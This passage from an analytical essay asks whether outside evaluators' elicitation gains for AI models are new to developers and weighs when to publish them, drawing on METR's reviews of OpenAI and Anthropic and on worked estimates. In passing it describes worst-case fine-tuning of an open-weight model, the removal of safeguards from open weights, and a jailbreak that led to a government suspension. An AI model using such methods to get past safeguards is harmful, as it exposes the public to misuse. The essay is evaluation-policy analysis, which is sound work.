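| A dated internal record, such as a test log | The developer had the method by that date | A missing record proves little, because staff may never have written the method down |
| A specific statement by the developer | The developer did or didn't have the method | Companies like to appear ahead, and whoever wrote the statement may not know what other teams had |
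| Adoption with credit | The developer found the method worth using and learned something from the outsider | The outsider may only have prompted the company to use something it already had |
| A later change in the developer's own evaluations | The outside finding may have influenced the company | The company may have planned the change anyway |
| A published score below the outsider's | The published set-up could be improved | The company may have a better set-up that it didn't publish |
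| Silence | Almost nothing | Secrecy, contracts and lack of interest all look the same from outside |

If the developer had a dated plan to try the method, that counts almost as much as a record of having used it, because a gain isn't new to a developer that was about to find it.

A developer's statement about what it knew is strong evidence only if it is specific. If a company says it tested a method in March and gained four points, an auditor can look for the test. OpenAI's assurance to METR that it had shared the techniques known to help "drastically" is much less useful, because it doesn't cover techniques with smaller gains.

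An evaluator's silence can be more informative when readers know that a review was under way. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes an arrangement under which Anthropic could veto publication, but METR could say publicly that it was conducting a review. If METR had announced the review and then published nothing, readers would have had some reason to suspect a disagreement, though they couldn't have told whether it concerned elicitation.

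### What OpenAI changed after an outside review

Published examples of a developer changing its elicitation after an outside finding are hard to find. The clearest one involves gpt-oss. Because anyone could modify the model once it was released, OpenAI first tried to find out how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model with web browsing on biology tasks related to creating threats, and on capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges.

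METR (2025) and other outsiders reviewed the method without running experiments of their own. They read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini after similar fine-tuning. OpenAI asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, seven of them about elicitation, and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those seven. OpenAI counts 9 of the 17 as implemented, while METR's table adds up to 8.

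Several of the changes made the results easier to interpret but didn't improve the model's performance. For example, OpenAI added graphs showing how scores rise with more attempts and reported refusals separately from other failures.

One of METR's recommendations, to fine-tune on data more like ProtocolQA (the test about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong), might have raised performance. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 hadn't beaten the expert baseline, so a later model's score on it could determine whether OpenAI classified that model as High risk. OpenAI responded by adding laboratory protocols into which o3 had deliberately introduced errors. But in the model card, OpenAI describes this as a test to confirm that such data gave no harmful uplift. METR may therefore have changed OpenAI's training without finding any gain.

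For other recommendations, OpenAI seems to have had the expertise already. In its cyber evaluations, it tested internal "Best of K" scaffolding, which makes several attempts and keeps the best. It declined to extend the technique to every evaluation because it had done some of the experiments elsewhere and expected little further gain. The team also checked its fine-tuning settings with internal researchers and changed them where necessary.

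OpenAI later wrote that the reviewers' feedback had led to changes in the final fine-tuning process, but this doesn't show that METR taught OpenAI a new technique. The reviewers may have improved the risk tests largely by getting the people who ran them to use what their colleagues already knew. That would be valuable for safety but add little or nothing to the performance OpenAI can get from its models.

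The early draft is a dated record that could show how much OpenAI changed. METR originally mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper when it discussed OpenAI's criteria for High capability. OpenAI asked METR to remove the passage because OpenAI treats the content of drafts as confidential.

### Changes at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also led to revisions, though not to any documented change in elicitation. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tools, and reported that none believed it could. METR objected that one of them had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR (2026) had already reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the same model, and expected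 the public version to follow the later one.

A programmer's account of a product change comes closer. *Introducing Beads* (Yegge, 2025) presented software that gives coding agents a to-do list stored in Git, a system for tracking changes to files. In a note on the essay, Yegge writes that Beads inspired Claude Code's Tasks tool, which replaced a to-do tool he considered broken. He adds that Anthropic credited him in a blog post but soon took it down.

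If Yegge is right, Anthropic improved a scaffold by learning from an independent builder. It is less clear whether the idea was new to the company, which already had a to-do tool and may have been working on a better one. Yegge also gives no measurement of how much Tasks improved performance. This kind of evidence is easily lost, because anyone who looked after the credit disappeared would have seen only an unexplained product update.

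### An invented example

This example, with invented numbers, shows how to calculate how much each piece of evidence should change a reader's mind. Suppose an outsider reports a new way to make a coding agent check its work, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the developer lacked it. In 1,000 such cases, the developer would lack the method in 200 and have it in 800.

The outsider then beats the developer's published score. Suppose the chance of this is 0.9 if the developer lacked the method and 0.5 if the developer already had it, since companies don't always publish their best results. That leaves 180 cases in which the developer lacked the method and 400 in which the developer had it. The chance that the gain was new to the developer is now 180 out of 580, or 31 per cent.

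Suppose the developer then adopts the method and credits the outsider, and the chance of its doing so is 0.4 if it lacked the method and 0.05 if it already had it. Of the remaining cases, 72 in which the developer lacked the method and 20 in which it had it fit this evidence. The chance that it lacked the method therefore rises to 72 out of 92, or 78 per cent, a far larger change than the higher score produced.

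The starting figure also matters a lot:

| Chance at the start that the developer lacked the gain | After the outsider beats the published score | After adoption with credit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 43% |
| 10% | 17% | 62% |
| 20% | 31% | 78% |
| 50% | 64% | 94% |

Someone who initially sees a 5 per cent chance that the developer lacked the method should still think, after both pieces of evidence, that the developer probably had it. Someone who starts at 50 per cent should be nearly certain that the developer lacked it. People who agree on all the facts of a case can therefore reach different conclusions because their initial estimates differ.

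The assumed chances need as much scrutiny. If the developer's published score came from a deliberately plain set-up, the outsider would probably beat it whether or not the developer already had the method. Setting both chances to 0.9 leaves the estimate at 20 per cent. But if the developer had published its best result after a serious effort, the chance of beating it with a method the developer already had might be only 0.1. If the other chance stayed at 0.9, beating the score would raise the estimate from 20 to 69 per cent.

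The value of 0.05 for adoption is probably too low for a review like METR's, where the developer has asked for advice and promised to record its response. Raising it to 0.2 reduces the final figure from 78 to 47 per cent.

Under the original assumptions, the chance that the developer says nothing is 0.6 if it lacked the method and 0.95 if it had it. Silence therefore lowers the estimate from 31 to 22 per cent. It is slight evidence against novelty here only because the example assumes that developers often credit outsiders for new methods. If they rarely did, silence would hardly change the estimate.

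### Why developers might know more, and why they might miss things

Developers train their models and also use them every day, which is the best reason to start with a low figure. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that Claude Tag, which works inside the chat program Slack, now lands 65 per cent of the product engineering changes for the team behind Claude Code. Engineers who depend on a model this much often see its mistakes and have a strong incentive to correct them. They can also pass problems to colleagues who train the next model, which outsiders can't do.

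OpenAI makes a related argument about gpt-oss. It invited outsiders to review its fine-tuning experiments rather than repeat them because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. An outsider who can't run an experiment is unlikely to find a better way to do it.

Developers also know details of training that outsiders have to reconstruct. Nexairi reports on a paper by Borislav Mavrin, who reached 60.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with the smaller gpt-oss model, close to OpenAI's published 60.7 per cent. To do this, Mavrin had to work out that the model calls tools familiar from its training even when nobody has told it they are available. OpenAI hadn't documented this behaviour, but it presumably knew which tools it had trained the model to use. Another outsider who made a discovery like this and saw the score rise could reasonably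 but wrongly believe that the discovery was new to everyone.

The best reason to start with a higher figure is that there are far more possible combinations of prompts, tools and scaffolds than a company's staff have time to test. Staff spend most of their testing time on products, where a method that makes answers slow or expensive may not be worth pursuing. The people who test for dangerous abilities may lack both the time and the tools that the product teams have.

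Anthropic (2026) admits to gaps of this sort in an October 2024 entry on its page of safety policy updates. During its first year under the policy, some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step, or making several attempts and keeping the best. The company recorded these omissions in an internal report at the time. It also finished one round of evaluations three days late so that staff could improve the elicitation, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

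The two standard techniques missing from Anthropic's tests may not have mattered much. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company estimates that they might have produced "slightly better model performance", and it considered the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low. Both techniques were already public, so an outsider who added them to Anthropic's tests might have beaten its scores without finding anything the company didn't know.

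Daily use helps less with a model only a few weeks old. In its review of the staff survey, METR doubted that employees could judge the upper limit of elicitation for models they had spent little time with. The company has to decide how dangerous a model is before release, when few people have used it for long.

A company may have better methods than any outsider but fail to use them in its risk tests. Outsiders would then often improve on the company's risk results, but seldom with a method new to the company. METR's review of gpt-oss and Anthropic's admission both fit this pattern. Two cases can't establish how common it is, but they are a reason to start with a fairly low estimate of how often outsiders' methods are new to the developer, even when the developer's testing was poor.

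### A developer's score as a lower bound

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer's evaluation can only give a lower bound on what a model can do, because it measures what the developer's own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget brought out. A third party with a better scaffold, more computing power or different intuitions about the model's strengths can exceed that bound.

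One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but without further assumptions, no finite number of failed attempts shows that it can't, because it might still succeed with another set-up. A developer could therefore work carefully and still report too low a figure.

This is a strong argument for outside testing, but it is weak evidence on whether outsiders find new methods. The third party's score is also only a lower bound, and the developer may be able to exceed it in turn. The argument shows that a third party can do better than the developer, but not how often this happens.

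Riegler and colleagues accept that the argument also supports restricting access to models. If a company can't know what other people will get out of a model, limiting who can use it is a reasonable precaution. They don't think this removes the need for testing, and they want developers to publish results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. Published scores would then be better evidence of what the developer knew, because readers could see whether an outsider had beaten a plain prompt or the result of months of work.

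### A test with sealed predictions

Most of the uncertainty comes from asking what a developer knew after the outsider has already announced a result. A developer could remove much of it by recording its knowledge beforehand. A test of this kind could build on METR's suggestion that a second team try to beat an evaluator's result, and on its advice to compare evaluators' projections with what agents later achieve. It could work like this:

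1. The developer and the outsider agree on a model version, a token budget and a deadline, for example six weeks. An independent referee holds a set of test tasks that neither has seen.
2. The developer gives the referee its best set-up and a sealed document. The document lists the methods it has tried or plans to try, with the gain it expects from each, and the probability that an outsider will beat its best score by various margins.
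3. The outsider works on the model without seeing the document. Meanwhile, a team at the developer continues its own work without seeing the outsider's.
4. The referee runs all the set-ups on the hidden tasks, then opens the document.

The developer's continuing work in step 3 helps answer whether it was about to find the same method.

| Outsider's score | Method in the sealed document | Likely interpretation |
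|---|---|---|
| Clearly above the developer's | Absent | The gain was probably new to the developer |
| Clearly above the developer's | Listed, with a much smaller expected gain | The developer knew the method but underestimated it |
| Clearly above the developer's | Listed as planned work | The outsider only got there sooner |
| Level with or below the developer's | Absent | The method may still be new, so the referee should add it to the developer's set-up and run the tasks again |

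The predictions have to be precise. In Anthropic's survey, the lowest answer employees could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 49 per cent. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 per cent or letting people enter any percentage. Nobody should then press employees to change their answers. Anthropic followed up with five employees whose first answers implied that the model was more capable, and METR thought this could bias the result, although it saw no sign of strong pressure.

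Sealing the document with an independent referee matters because outsiders can't easily rely on a developer's private record. After METR asked for clear criteria for High capability, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. METR suggested that developers could give such thresholds to outside reviewers before each evaluation, even if the thresholds needed updating for new tests.

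A developer could try to cheat by listing every method it could think of. The referee could prevent most of this by counting only methods described in enough detail to run, with a predicted gain for each. An honest list could also leave out a method the company knew about because its writers didn't ask the right team. To catch such omissions, evaluators embedded at the company could search its internal records for the outsider's method after the test. The referee would also have to keep the rest of the list secret, since few companies would hand over their best techniques if a competitor might read them.

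## What publishing an outside finding changes

A gain can be new to a developer and still leave AI progress almost unchanged. Publishing it causes a spillover only if five things are true of at least one developer:

1. The company lacks the method.
2. Somebody there learns of it.
3. The company can make it work with its own models and products.
4. The company would not soon have found it anyway.
5. The company's next model would not have brought the same gain without it.

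Auto-GPT, one of the open-source agents that METR tested in 2024, shows how an evaluator's work can spread without passing all five. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card described tests by ARC Evals, as METR was then called. *Managing risks of our own work* (2023), which Beth Barnes posted on behalf of ARC Evals, reports that Auto-GPT's creator said this description had inspired him. But ARC Evals thought a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, partly because LangChain had developed independently and earlier. Auto-GPT also did worse than METR's simplest scaffold, so the description seems to have spread interest in agents more than it improved them.

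A published scaffold may not work in a new setting without changes. When METR tried LangChain's version of a ReAct agent, the agent performed very poorly without code that METR added to handle long outputs and commands that ran too long. METR couldn't use two other published designs, Reflexion and LATS, because they depend on an agent being able to submit several answers and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks don't allow. A company that reads about a new scaffold may need weeks to adapt it, and may then find that the scaffold doesn't suit its product.

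### An estimate for two invented findings

The five conditions can be reduced to a simple estimate:

spillover = size of the gain × months brought forward × share of developers that lacked the method and adopt it

If the gain is in percentage points, the result is in point-months. One point-month means the average developer's models score one point higher for one month. The months run from when a company has the method working to when it would have found the method on its own or when its next model makes the method pointless, whichever comes first.

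Suppose ten equally important companies develop models, and ordinary progress raises their scores on a broad test by 2 points a month. An evaluator publishes a scaffold that makes an agent keep a list of the ideas it has ruled out, which adds 4 points at the same token budget. Four companies have nothing like it, and three of them adopt it, which takes a month. Their next models arrive in month four and keep such lists without prompting, so the companies benefit from the scaffold for three months. Without the publication, they would have thought of the idea in month six, after the new models had made it unnecessary.

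Another evaluator shows that raising the token budget from 10 to 50 million adds 8 points. All ten companies know that more tokens help, but one had stopped at 10 million because it believed its scores had levelled off. It raises its budget the day it reads the paper, two months earlier than it otherwise would have.

| | New scaffold | Measurement of larger budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gain | 4 points | 8 points |
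| Months brought forward | 3 | 2 |
| Share of developers that lacked it and adopt it | 3 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Spillover | 3.6 point-months | 1.6 point-months |

Spread over a year, 3.6 point-months raise the average company's score by 0.3 points. If scores rise by 2 points a month, that puts the company four or five days ahead of where it would have been. The measurement's headline gain is twice as large, but it puts the company only about two days ahead. The company also has to pay for five times as many tokens, so it probably can't offer customers the improvement at the same price.

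The result depends heavily on how novel the method is and how long it stays useful. If nine of the ten companies had lacked the scaffold and it had kept working with new models for a full year, the spillover would be 43.2 point-months, which would put the average company nearly two months ahead. That would be a serious contribution to AI progress. Most documented outside findings look much more like the smaller case, because the methods were familiar or new models soon caught up.

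The estimate counts every company equally, so it overstates the effect on the most capable models if only the weaker companies lacked the method. It understates the effect if the gain helps a company's agents do AI research, since that could speed up development of the next model too. It also can't account for a finding that gives someone else a better idea.

### Who can use the finding

The developer of the tested model often gains the least from publication, because it is the company most likely to know the method already. Its rivals may have spent less time on the same problem. They can try a published scaffold on their own models immediately, but a method that depends on details of the tested model's training may be useless to them.

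Makers of open-weight models, and people who build on those models, can gain a great deal if their current scaffold, the software around the model, is poor. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better scaffolds. On a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, publicly ranked scaffolds for the same model had success rates from about 20 to 80 per cent. Using an open-weight model, AgentFlow also found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, and the vendor confirmed all ten. That run used 192 graphics processors for a week, so not everyone could repeat it.

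A scaffold can even supply a skill that the model lacks. Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a C program of about 550 lines and attacked it with a model of only 1.2 billion parameters. The full set-up found all nine, but without the handmade components, such as prepared attack inputs, the model couldn't trigger any. Riegler and colleagues had tuned the set-up on those same flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would work on other software. Still, anyone who copied the set-up would benefit from months of expert work.

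A finding that developers already know can still be useful to ordinary users. An accountant whose agent keeps losing track of a long job benefits from a published scaffold even if every AI company has used the same idea for a year. The budget measurement would help her decide when a longer run is worth the money.

People who want to misuse a model learn the same things from a published finding. If the model runs on the developer's servers, they still have to get past its safeguards, and the developer can watch for suspicious use. They can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall the weights. Every technique published later that works on that model therefore adds to what they can do with it, even if the technique was tested on a different model.

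How much this matters depends on how dangerous the models already are. When Claude Opus 4 was new, Greenblatt guessed in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that the models of the time would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year without any safeguards. If that guess is even roughly right, a technique that helps attackers slightly could do far more harm through misuse than by putting a developer two days ahead.

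### Christiano's argument for sharing

The fullest defence of publication is by Paul Christiano, who helped start ARC Evals and later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that evaluators should publish their tasks, their results and detailed accounts of what agents do well and badly. He thought they should also publish details of agent design that might slightly improve on the state of the art, when they can't easily separate those details from the results.

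He accepted that this could speed up AI. Investors who had underestimated the models might spend more, and researchers might use the results to build better models. But he made the "wild guess" that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

His main reason was that people outside the field learn the most. Staff who work with language models already know roughly what the models can do, while officials and other scientists depend on published evidence. AI companies were also already pushing so hard that more enthusiasm would add relatively little. But he thought policy responded strongly to clear information about capabilities, and a developer that underestimates its own model is likely to spend too little on security. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of per cent.

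Christiano also doubted that any single publication affects the pace of research much. Several people independently came up with step-by-step prompting within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI had discussed it internally before training the model.

His more unusual argument is that improving agents early slows later progress, because it uses up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise make later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers and governments will be working much harder on the risks. On those guesses, the day lost now and the half day gained later cancel out. But he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible for the later slowdown. If a later day is still worth twice as much, the result ranges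 from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8.

The argument that publishing now gains time later is weaker than it was. It depended on agents receiving little investment compared with the models themselves, and Christiano noted that publishing in a heavily funded area could lose time later instead. Anthropic and OpenAI now sell agents as major products, so publishing a better scaffold today probably gains little or no time.

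He also believed that agents built from steps people can read are safer than larger models trained end to end. One critic replied that the fastest way to build agents would be more end-to-end training, which is hard to audit. Both were partly right, since today's models reason at length in text and use tools, but developers get much of that ability from reinforcement learning. The critic still agreed that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, because the argument about who learns from it doesn't depend on agents being safe.

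### The debate over an overhang

Christiano used the word "overhang" for a situation in which small investments could greatly improve the performance of existing AI. Alfour, who has studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, argued on LessWrong in late 2025 that an overhang exists and that companies are making it worse by starting on the next model before anyone has fully explored the current one. People kept finding new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release, and he expected the same of later models. A safety rule that takes effect at a certain level of capability might therefore come too late, because a model could reach that level before any test shows it.

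Several commenters disagreed. One thought the overhang had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out most of the easily reached abilities. On this view, extra computation might get results 6 to 12 months early, but at an impractical cost. Another asked for an example of a task that a current model fails but could do with better elicitation, and said that in their experience models mostly failed because they were not intelligent enough. Alfour replied that people would know much more about using these models in three years, even if nobody could name an example yet.

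A third commenter suggested a better test, which was to check whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people elicited as much from them as possible. UK AISI's work on token budgets has since partly answered this. On its cyber tasks, the larger budget was worth about as many months of progress as the first commenter had guessed, but at a modest cost. On software tasks, it added almost nothing. So there was an overhang in late 2025, but its size varied greatly between fields.

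In the same discussion, Alfour criticised METR and AI Village, a project that tests agents in public, arguing that evaluators must either miss capabilities or do "public competitive elicitation & amplification work".

One commenter replied that METR had worked hard on its scaffolds and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. The commenter was referring to METR's GPT-4 study, which measured gains in percentage points rather than months, so "six months" is shorthand. The comparison still weakens both halves of the dilemma, because if an evaluator's scaffold adds little, publishing it speeds up developers very little, and an evaluator who doesn't build one won't miss much.

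That reasoning works best for tasks on which developers have trained their models heavily, and is less convincing for work such as running a shop or operating a web browser. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop and blamed many of the model's mistakes on a lack of scaffolding. An evaluator could find a larger gain on this kind of work, and publishing it would be more likely to help developers.

In the second half of the argument, Alfour also treats all good elicitation as competitive. But an evaluator who runs a familiar scaffold with a larger token budget can find a capability that governments had missed, without giving developers a new technique. The evaluator also doesn't have to make the work public.

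### What silence costs

Governments and companies have tied precautions to test results. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed frontier safety commitments. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, points out that such policies rely on accurate evaluations. If a company has promised stronger security once a model can carry out a certain attack, and the model fails every published test of that attack, nobody outside the company has a reason to ask for it.

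The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how much a publication corrects. In the invented example, suppose eight in ten governments had relied on scores from the 10-million-token budget and would have kept doing so for another six months. The measurement then corrects an error of 8 points for six months in 80 per cent of governments, which is 38.4 point-months, compared with 1.6 for the spillover to developers. A point-month of error in a government office isn't worth the same as a point-month of AI progress, so this doesn't prove that publication is worthwhile. But it shows how a finding can change very little at AI companies and a great deal elsewhere, as Christiano expected.

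Even well-informed people underestimate models. Shortly after GPT-4's release, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what the model could do (quoted in Willison, 2023). In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a forecaster who had since joined METR wrote that software engineering predictions from 14 January already seemed much too conservative the following month. Better elicitation alone would not have corrected those predictions, because they concerned future models. But an official who sees only old or plain test results is likely to be further off.

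Secrecy can also hurt safety researchers. A commenter on Christiano's post worried that secrecy would leave them behind while people working on capabilities discussed the same ideas freely. The commenter thought this had already happened when agents like AgentGPT appeared and surprised many people who worked on safety.

### The choices open to an evaluator

In August 2023, ARC Evals published tests of agents based on GPT-4 and Claude, but left out complete transcripts and the more detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. Other safety researchers could ask for more, and ARC Evals planned to share some of the material with AI labs and policymakers. *Managing risks of our own work* explains that ARC Evals' best guess was that fuller publication would have reduced risk, but it held back because some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns and there had been little public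 discussion.

This policy protected against copying by independent builders and criminals. It did much less to prevent spillover, because AI labs were among those due to receive unpublished material and could make the most use of it. METR later became more open. In March 2024, Kinniment and Barnes announced the release of its evaluation resources, including agents that others could use.

An evaluator with a new finding has four main choices, if its contract leaves it free to choose.

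| Choice | Facts that favour it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the method and the result | Most developers know the method; other people need to check the result | Anyone can copy the method at once |
| Publish only the result | The method is new and hard to guess; the size of the gain matters for policy | Outsiders can't check the claim, and it tells them there is something to look for |
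| Tell the developer first | The model is unreleased or runs only on the developer's servers, so the company can still improve its safeguards | The company may get a gain it lacked |
| Withhold it from the public | The method is new, easy to copy, useful mainly for harm and works on open-weight models | Governments and users go on underestimating the model, unless the evaluator briefs them privately |

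In computer security, it is normal to tell the developer first so that it can repair a flaw before criminals hear about it. With an elicitation gain, there may be nothing to repair. The developer can correct its risk assessment and tighten its safeguards, but it can also use the method in its next product. If the evaluator's main worry is faster AI progress, and the developer lacks the method, a private report could cause much of the spillover that the evaluator hoped to avoid. A private report makes more sense if the main worry is misuse of a model that only the developer can run, but it achieves very little for an open-weight model already on the internet.

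Evaluators can publish some results without revealing the method behind them. For example, they could report that an unnamed scaffold adds 4 points without explaining how it works. But reporting that 50 million tokens produce better results than 10 million reveals the whole method. Evaluators can also combine results across models. One commenter feared that labs would compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task across all models. ARC Evals had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task.

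Readers of a published evaluation need to know how the result compares with what other tools can do. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned both off for all its customers. Riegler and colleagues recount that Anthropic believed the reason was a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read code and fix its flaws. The company objected that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after CAISI tested the safeguards.

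Anthropic then drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak gets a zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result with similar time and set-up and no extra expert help. Evaluators could likewise report elicitation gains over both the best public set-up and a plain one.

The case for publishing the budget measurement in the invented example in full is strong. Nine of the ten developers learn nothing they can use, and most governments learn that they have been underestimating the models. The misuse risk is real, because a criminal can also buy more tokens, but running an agent for longer is easy to think of.

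Whether to publish the scaffold is harder to decide. If the evaluator has good reason to think that most developers have something similar, publishing it in full speeds up AI development by only a few days and lets other people check the result. If it seems new to all of them and likely to work on the next generation of models, the evaluator should probably publish the size of the gain and share the method only with government testers. But the evaluator usually can't tell which is true without asking the developers, and a question detailed enough to get a useful answer may reveal the method.
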